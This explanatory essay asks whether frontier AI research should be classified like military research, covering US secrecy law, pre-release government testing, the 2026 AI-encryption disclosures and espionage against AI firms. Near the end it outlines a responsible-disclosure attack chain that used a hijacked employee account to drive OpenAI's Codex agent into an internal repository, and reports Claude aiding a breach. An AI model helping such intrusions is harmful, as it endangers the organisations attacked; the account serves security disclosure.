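# Should frontier AI research be classified like military research?

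## What classification means and what an AI company has to keep secret

Frontier AI research means building and studying the most capable AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do most of it and largely decide for themselves what to publish. With military research, the government pays for the work, chooses who may see it and prosecutes people who reveal it. As AI models have become useful for hacking, intelligence work and war, some people have proposed handling frontier AI the same way. Others want the science to stay open, or want only a few dangerous items kept secret.

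*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a full classification scheme. Certain agencies would gain the power to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government. Scientists could publish their findings only after the government cleared them, and anyone who published sooner would face much the same consequences as someone who leaked other classified information.

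Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, which makes unauthorised disclosure punishable. In the United States, Congress has passed laws on parts of the subject, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The order now in force is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that supervises classification, still cited it as the source of the rules in August 2026, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

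### Levels, clearances and release

Under the order, an official may classify information only if they can identify or describe the harm that disclosure would do to national security. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The information must also fall into one of eight categories, several of which could fit AI work: cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. An official who significantly doubts the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

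The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written delegation can make the first decision to classify information, which is called original classification. Far more people apply those decisions than make them. Anyone who summarises a secret report, or draws on it in a new document, must carry over its marking. This is called derivative classification, and under the Code of Federal Regulations employees of private contractors do it too. In fiscal 2016 the government counted 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones, or about 1,400 for each original (Price, 2017, *National Archives*). The count is a decade old, but the proportion explains how a few original decisions can lead to classification across a whole field of work.

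A person needs three things before seeing a classified document: a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The clearance is official permission, given after a background check, to see classified information up to a set level. Applicants who work for contractors fill in a long questionnaire and give fingerprints. Investigators then check records and sometimes conduct interviews, and some agencies add a polygraph. Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) call for examining "a sufficient period of a person's life". Need to know means that a cleared person may see only the secrets their task requires, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

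Compartmentalisation applies the same rule to the organisation by dividing secret work so that each group sees only its own part. In an AI laboratory organised this way, the people who design a training run and the people who test the finished model might all hold Top Secret clearances and still know almost nothing of each other's results. The order allows a stricter version, the special access program, when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal access rules will not protect it. Unless the president authorises someone else, only a few top officials and their deputies can create one. They must keep the number of people with access small, and for the most sensitive programs an agency head may limit ISOO's access to its director.

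Classification is supposed to be temporary. The classifying official sets a date or event for release. Without an earlier date, the default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. Had it been classified for ten years that month instead, it would still be secret in December 2026, with about six months left. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, but agencies can get exemptions for subjects such as code systems, advanced weapons technology and weapons of mass destruction, and some of these last 50 years or more.

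Any US person can also ask the originating agency to declassify something, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and can appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials. The process is slow. ISOO put the panel's backlog at over 1,200 appeals in August 2026. More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline.

### What a company must do before it may hold secrets

A private company that wants classified work first needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company as a whole is eligible for access to classified information. The company cannot apply for one itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and its access must serve a real government need. The company must be organised under American law,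 operate on American territory and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, the employee responsible for facility security and the employee responsible for insider threats must each hold a clearance.

If a foreign investor has enough power over a company to put secrets at risk, the government will withhold the company's clearance until it fixes the problem. Fixes range from passing a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters to physically separating the unit that does the secret work.

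Classification also limits who can do the work. The clearance process can start only after a person has been hired or has accepted a written offer, and only if the job requires access to classified information, according to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon body that handles background investigations. A company may not build up a reserve of cleared workers for later. Non-citizens are almost entirely excluded. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a limited authorisation in rare cases, where a foreigner has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. This exception never covers Top Secret, nuclear or intelligence information, so a foreign researcher could not use it to work on a Top Secret model.

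Even a cleared company with cleared staff needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* requires approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms. The detail is considerable:

- A safe holding Top Secret documents needs extra protection, such as a check by a cleared employee every two hours or an alarm that brings responders within 15 minutes, under the Code of Federal Regulations.
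- In a secured room, vents larger than 96 square inches need bars, grilles, baffles or an alarm, and windows that would let an outsider watch the work need covering, under the Code of Federal Regulations.
- The company inventories its Top Secret material every year, and two authorised people must take part in destroying any of it.

These controls extend to information on computers. Classified model weights would have to sit on systems that the government had authorised for the purpose.

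### Which information the order reaches

Most of what AI companies know can't be classified under Executive Order 13526, however sensitive it is. The order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government.

Under the contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it meets two conditions. It must incorporate classified information that the company had already received, and the government must own it at least in part, control it, or have had it produced. Suppose a cleared AI company uses its own money and data to discover a much cheaper way to train models. If the company thinks the method may merit classification, it has to guard the method as though it were secret and send it to the interested agency for a ruling. But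 the agency could not classify the method under the order, because it meets neither condition. If the same company adapts a model for an intelligence agency under contract, using secret reports as training material, the adapted model would probably meet both.

The order's second limit is that it exempts basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". Basic research that is clearly related to national security is not exempt. The order also does not define "control", which leaves some doubt about private work that the government has partly paid for or supplied with data.

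A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear weapons information, and the order does not change it. The Act makes a category of information called Restricted Data secret wherever it arises, even in a private laboratory with no government contract. This doctrine is known as "born secret".

### State secrets and company secrets

AI companies keep a great deal of information secret on their own. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company alone decides what to treat as a trade secret, without an official's approval or a finding that disclosure would cause damage, and it can keep the secret for as long as it likes. Its employees and business partners sign nondisclosure agreements with the company, while people with security clearances sign them with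 the government, even if they work for a private company.

A company can show its trade secrets to anyone it chooses, such as investors, an outside testing group or a customer. Courts and legislatures can sometimes compel it to show them to others. Much of what the government sees of frontier models before release depends on the company's consent. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says the AI executive order of June 2026 "encourages" developers to give the government 30 days of access before release. Once work is classified, the company can no longer choose who sees it, and may not brief even its own directors unless they have the clearance and the need to know. Government contracts can also restrict outside scrutiny. Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, reports an order of November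 2026 under which contractors must report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

The penalties for leaking classified information and stealing trade secrets are more similar than one might expect. Executive Order 13526 provides only workplace sanctions for mishandling classified information, such as reprimand, suspension, dismissal and loss of access. Prison sentences come from statutes, above all the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years for unauthorised disclosure of national defence information and far heavier sentences for passing it to a foreign government. A company whose secrets leak usually sues for damages or a court order, but stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

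The two systems differ more in what happens after a leak. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes common knowledge, and a rival who works out the same method independently may use or publish it. Classified information stays classified even after a newspaper prints it, and contractors must keep guarding it until the government tells them otherwise.

### Five things an AI company could keep secret

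"AI secrets" can mean at least five things: model weights, algorithmic secrets, the existence of a capability, the results of safety tests, and how customers use a model. They leak in different ways, and Executive Order 13526 treats them differently.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the open internet. Protecting weights mostly requires computer and building security, and the government can help with that without classifying anything. A presidential memo of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies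 to move faster on AI*).

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train better or cheaper models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training method and how the company had assembled the data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the security of these methods as a separate problem from the security of weights. The two need different defences. Weights are a very large file, and copying them leaves traces on a network, but an engineer may be able to explain a method in a conversation or take that knowledge to a new job. A rival who learns the methods, and has enough chips and data, can also build the next model, while stolen weights provide only the current one.

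A company may also hide what a model can do, or that the model exists at all. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and for about seven months the public did not know what it could do. Knowing that something is possible can help a competitor, even without details of how it was done, because the competitor then knows the effort is worth making. Executive Order 13526 lets US agencies keep this kind of secret by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified.

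Safety tests measure things like whether a model will help someone build a weapon and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card, which reports such tests, about three weeks later. Test results can have a different legal status from the model. If a government agency runs the tests, the results meet the ownership condition of Executive Order 13526 because the government produced them, even though the company owns the model.

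The last item is what customers do with the model. In 2017 Google began supplying image recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage, and the public learned of Google's part from press reports in March 2018. The company often doesn't get to decide whether such uses are secret. If the customer is an army or an intelligence service, its plans and operations clearly fall within the order's categories, and the company's engineers may never find out what their model was used for.

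## What governments already keep secret about frontier models

Executive Order 13526 leaves most of what an AI company knows outside the classification system. The US government still keeps secrets about the companies' models, mainly by classifying its own tests of them and by agreeing with the companies on what to publish. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the newest of these tests. The order is public (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), but officials have published much less about how they carry it out.

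### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order is mostly about hacking. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, and the order is meant to get such models to defenders early. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that could receive them, so it does not treat the models themselves as military secrets.

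Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build a system for testing models before release. The Pentagon, which the order calls the Department of War, was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), its code-breaking and signals intelligence service. Homeland Security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

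The system starts with a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. Officials also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't include the tests or the threshold, or explain why they are classified. One likely reason is that a realistic hacking test includes working attacks. Another is that a developer could train a model on published questions, which would make the score meaningless.

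The NSA director makes the determination after consulting CISA's director, the president's advisers on cybersecurity and science, and others in the Pentagon. Read strictly, the sentence that grants this power covers only where the threshold lies. But the order names nobody else to apply the threshold to particular models, and whoever sets a secret threshold largely controls which models are above it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as giving the NSA the final decision, and calls this a significant choice because the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian government body that tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has only a consulting role in building the system.

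A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. Asking may be the only way to find out, because the developer can't check its model against criteria it hasn't seen, as Ropes & Gray point out. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An employee who wanted to see the tests behind a result would presumably have to hold a security clearance and have a need to know.

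If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no interval between that release and the public one.

The order does not define "access" either. It could mean using the model over a network or receiving a copy of the weights, which would be much more sensitive. Access must come with confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections, but the agencies and companies still had to work out the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's design and training data. The answers would give the government algorithmic secrets, and the Research Service adds that a federal store of such details could attract attackers.

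The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing partners and does not require anyone to publish their names. A bank or software company chosen as a partner could work with the most capable models before its competitors, so Ropes & Gray expects the choice to matter commercially.

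Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models, so a company can stay out of the system without breaking the order. The clause does not stop officials from using powers outside section 3, however. By July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does not give the legal basis.

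The order mainly affects one of the five things an AI company could keep secret, the results of safety tests. Classifying those results may also hide a capability that the government's tests are the first to reveal. The order does not make the model's weights or training methods more secret from the public than the company already has.

### The unpublished framework

The departments had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had not released the framework, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to the document. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order contains a clause against licensing.

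Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested American models before release. If the framework does forbid sharing, an unpublished American rule would limit what an allied government could learn about models its citizens use.

Before the order, NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also did not include every frontier company. In 2026, the test criteria became secret as well as the results, and an intelligence agency now sets them.

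The administration did publish a separate list of voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord does not replace the unpublished framework, but officials soon invoked it.

### AI and encryption, summer to December 2026

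The best-documented case of a government and AI companies jointly keeping a capability secret concerns encryption, the mathematics that makes bank logins, private messages and military communications unreadable to outsiders. Widely used methods such as RSA rely on problems that would take ordinary computers impossibly long to solve. Cryptographers have long expected large quantum computers to solve them eventually, so NIST has issued post-quantum cryptography standards, which rely on different mathematics, to replace these methods. In June 2026 Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

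That summer, AI companies began privately telling the government that AI might threaten the old methods sooner. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a report for the news site Axios, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI of much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei identifies no sources for this account, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed part of it. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them. They are withholding the exact dates, so VandeHei's report is the only source for the summer start.

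Reports differ on who then asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do so some weeks earlier, and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. VandeHei also writes that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption itself. Keeping the work in a small team would compartmentalise it inside a private company without the government having to classify it.

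The public learned of the problem gradually and not very clearly. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government, and independent experts judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Many readers connected the two announcements. Matishak and Martin could not tell that day whether the warning referred to Anthropic's paper, and the companies did not confirm until 5 December that it referred to something else.

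The NSA warned of a "significant threat" from the discoveries and quantum computing together, in an advisory quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cybersecurity office said in a statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. But even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

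The NSA did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries, Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In its guidance, the agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed in a post quoted by Tsai that he had been briefed. He declined to give details but told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography was affected. Within about a day of the warning, the public knew that a secret existed and had a strong hint about its subject. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning and that the most common form of RSA was not broken.

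In their statement of 5 December, the two companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries, and they described testing their models' cryptographic abilities as ongoing. This suggests that at least some of the work continued, although restricted access would also fit the reported arrangement with a small team.

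Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, said in a statement the same day that it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". In public, officials were thus relying on a voluntary promise rather than a secrecy law.

VandeHei's report appeared a day later and went beyond encryption. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he mostly approves of it. He does not name the models or the companies, or explain how officials can reject a model under a voluntary system. "Rejected" might mean a formal refusal, or only that a company dropped its plans after officials objected. The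 suspension of Anthropic's model earlier in the year makes the claim believable, but it involved only one model.

On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI, in response to reports that it had asked companies to pause code-breaking research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reported request remains an allegation from unnamed sources, and the agency disputes it. The two accounts may not fully conflict, since a pause confined to code-breaking would not necessarily slow AI in general.

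Until December, the companies and the government hid the fact that AI models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. Since then, they have hidden the details of the weaknesses and how the models found them. Those details do not fit neatly among the five things because they are discoveries made by a model, rather than a model or a training method. This sort of secret will probably become more common as models do more research.

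None of the public statements mentions a classification order covering the companies' findings, and Executive Order 13526 would not normally apply to them. The NSA can still classify its own analysis of the weaknesses.

### Frontier models on classified networks

Governments also hide how they use frontier models as customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, issued three days after the order, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Some of that use had already begun.

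In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. The model's weights were installed in 2025, and Venado now runs on a classified network with no connection to the internet. Customers ordinarily use OpenAI's models by sending questions over the internet to the company's computers. Venado's users can't do that, so OpenAI had to put the model on the laboratory's own machine.

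The transfer put a copy of the weights under government guard but did not make the model a state secret. OpenAI was selling its reasoning models to the public at the time, and other copies remained ordinary company property. The network hides the questions scientists ask the model, the data they supply and the answers they get, some of which could be Restricted Data. OpenAI's engineers cannot watch for misuse on the network as they can on their own service. The company said in its announcement that researchers with security clearances would advise on the safety of nuclear uses, so a few of its employees may know more about this work than their managers.

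In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that only people who work in classified environments can use. Anthropic said that these models refuse less often when given classified material and understand intelligence documents better. Although the company announced the models publicly, their detailed abilities and use are secret.

Nuclear safety testing is probably the oldest example of classified work on a frontier model. From April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's Claude would give away dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic disclosed that the tests had taken place but not what they found. A full report would have shown which answers were correct, and so revealed the information the tests were meant to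 protect. In 2025 the two organisations published a filter, built on the results, that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, but they kept the results themselves secret.

### What China restricts

China's secrecy law is broader than that of the United States, but China has not used it to keep its leading models from the public. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose revised version took effect in May 2024, lists science and technology among the fields in which information can be a state secret. It sets three levels of secrecy, which normally last up to 10, 20 and 30 years. People whose jobs involve state secrets need official approval to travel abroad, and for a period after leaving they face limits on travel and new employment. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if leaked.

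The law does not single out AI models. It clearly covers a researcher at a military institute, but whether it covers an engineer at a private AI company depends on whether the authorities have designated the work or the person as secret. Outsiders often cannot see these decisions.

Evidence of travel limits on private-sector AI researchers in China comes from press reports. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterwards The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had been barred from travelling freely and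 that its parent company was holding passports. Neither report cited a published rule. The limits could have been legal orders, informal warnings or company policy, and employees might not have known which.

Even so, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, with a paper describing how it had trained the model. The reported travel limits therefore mostly protect algorithmic secrets rather than the models themselves, because they restrict people who know the company's unpublished methods and its plans for the next model.

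## The case for treating frontier AI as military research

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should restrict the people who know its AI secrets, as China reportedly does, and do much more. At OpenAI he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security, and in 2024 the company fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. That June he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of its essays, "Lock Down the Labs", became the starting point for much of the later debate about handling AI like weapons research.

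The idea quickly found support in Washington. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The consultancy Gladstone AI had already begun to study how such a project might work. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), was published in April 2025 and drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Four months later, in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) called for a new classification system for the riskiest models. His support is unexpected because he has written extensively about the harm that excessive government secrecy does.

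### The argument

All three proposals argue that advanced AI will decide military power, that rival states are trying to steal it, and that companies cannot keep a determined state out. They conclude that the government must impose secrecy, vetting and guarded sites.

The claim about military power is a forecast. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, will give its owner "a decisive military advantage", comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. But they put more trust in deterrence. They expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, as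 Hatz (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. So someone can accept the forecast and still doubt that secrecy is the answer.

In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals the weights of an American model that can do AI research as well as the staff of the company that trained it. Thousands of copies of such a model could work on the next one, which would be better still at research, and progress might become extremely fast. With the stolen weights, China could start the same process, however far behind it had been. Both countries would then have strong reasons to skip safety work.

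No AI system has yet given a state a decisive military advantage. But the forecast of such an advantage is easier to take seriously than it was in 2024, because AI models have found weaknesses in encryption that governments and companies use every day.

Aschenbrenner distinguishes the theft of model weights from the theft of algorithmic secrets. He wrote in 2024 that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would do China little good, but that the weights of a model that could automate research would matter enormously and preparing to protect them would take years. He argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection at once, because the companies were already working out the methods they would use to build such a model.

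He also estimates that better methods make training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year the same result needs roughly a third as much computing as the year before. A rival whose methods are two years old would then need about ten times as much computing to match the leader, and a rival four years behind would need a hundred times as much. By comparison, he thinks US export controls on chips raise the cost of computing for Chinese developers perhaps threefold.

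He thinks companies can't protect these secrets alone because they lack the powers and the knowledge. The government can vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and it has decades of experience with foreign spies. The difference in legal powers is smaller than he implies, since stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a crash security programme by private companies, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the probability below 10%.

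Companies may also lack the motive to improve security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably knew that China had penetrated it and did not care. The researcher guessed that better security might lose them the race, while bad security would bring a minor penalty at most. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses ground to its competitors, although the country would gain if every company accepted one. A rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage.

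The weak point in this part of the argument is the government's own security record, which Aschenbrenner admits is imperfect. His examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, the agency he suggests should test AI companies' defences. The following year, attackers used one of those tools in WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. Like model weights, the tools were computer files, and the NSA was better placed than almost anyone to protect them.

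### What the state would impose

Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and as much physical protection as the most secure military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in the sealed rooms the government uses for intelligence material. They would accept constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar body would keep trying to break in to test the defences. He thinks this is feasible because only a few dozen people at each company need the details of any one breakthrough.

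He would phase in these measures. Companies could first copy the habits of secretive trading firms, which mostly keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the whole business in an hour's conversation. Tougher measures would follow as foreign spying increased. He argues that a gradual start would slow research less than a sudden crackdown later.

He wants the computers that run finished models to have the same protection as those that train them, since both hold the weights. This proposal has larger consequences than the others on his list, because the public could not use a model on a computer cut off from the internet. Applied in full, his plan would leave the best models available only at secure sites, the way scientists at Los Alamos use OpenAI's model on Venado.

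Harris and Harris plan for a national project in more detail. It would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because builders cannot add it later, and a supply chain free of Chinese components, which would take years to create. It would also run intelligence operations to disrupt rivals' AI projects. They examine several forms of government involvement, from contracts with the existing companies to nationalisation. They want controls modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked, and a way for civilians to benefit eventually.

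They also see the workforce as a risk. They write that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese government is known to use family and financial ties to recruit sources. Current clearance rules would exclude nearly all of these researchers, which would obviously harm the research.

Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed that the law require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does nothing to keep spies out. He would sort models into three tiers:

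| Tier | Oversight | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | No regulation, apart from minimal public disclosure | None |
| Intermediate risk | Mandatory transparency and safety evaluations | State-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights, new algorithms and new architectures |
| High risk | Secure data centres that the government audits, federal vetting and clearances for staff, continuous security training | A new classification system that makes the models, and the methods of building them, state secrets |

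A White House task force of company executives, independent scientists and national security officials would set the boundaries between tiers. It would consider how independently a model makes decisions, how well it plans strategically, whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to interfere, and whether it has both civilian and military uses. Models on sale in 2026 already carry out long tasks on their own and have military customers. A strict reading of these factors would therefore make current commercial products state secrets, while a loose one might leave all frontier models in the middle tier.

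Even the middle tier would put weights and algorithmic secrets under state control, although companies would still have to be open about safety tests. Arnold expects most AI development to stay in the low tier and be unaffected. He studies how secrecy expands, so it is surprising that he proposes nothing to stop the upper tiers from growing.

### What spies have taken from AI companies

The case for state secrecy is stronger if spies are already getting what it would protect. The clearest example is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted the material into the notes application on a work laptop, turned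 the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The stolen files were closest to algorithmic secrets. Ding already had access to Google's systems as an employee, so better defences against outside hackers would not have helped, but stricter vetting and compartmentalisation might have.

OpenAI has had at least two intrusions involving the same kind of secret. In early 2023, a hacker read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, The New York Times reported in 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

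The second intrusion, on 25 July 2026, was the work of researchers at the security firm Hacktron, who were looking for flaws in order to report them. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, explain how they did it:

- OpenAI's help forum ran on software called Discourse, which accepted images from users and passed some of them to a decoding program with an unrepaired flaw. A specially made image let the researchers run their own code on the forum's server.
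- People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because of a mistake in OpenAI's login system, the researchers could take over the account of anyone who did so, including employees.
- Employees' accounts gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which some of them had connected to the company's code. The researchers used one employee's Codex to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal code repository, and then stopped.

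Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that Claude helped a team of hackers find a flaw in a decoding program, and that the team spent under $3,000 on AI use. The whole process took less than 72 hours. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid a reward of $6,500.

A foreign intelligence service could surely afford the same attack many times over. The attack would have given it access to code, and perhaps to employees' emails and messages, all of which could contain algorithmic secrets. The researchers did not obtain weights, and they avoided learning anything sensitive, so nobody knows how much a spy would have found. An isolated network like the one Aschenbrenner wants would have blocked this route, because a help forum could not have led into it. But a correctly configured login system would have blocked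 it too, and OpenAI could fix its configuration without becoming a military laboratory.

The companies behave as though states are targeting them. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Some former spies in the industry earn $500,000. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026) comments on a report that OpenAI had found a spy in its office, though a commentary is weaker evidence than an indictment or a first-hand account.

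Other incidents show an interest in AI but don't involve a company's secrets. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes hackers who also impersonated an Anthropic employee while trying to get into the online accounts of American policy researchers.

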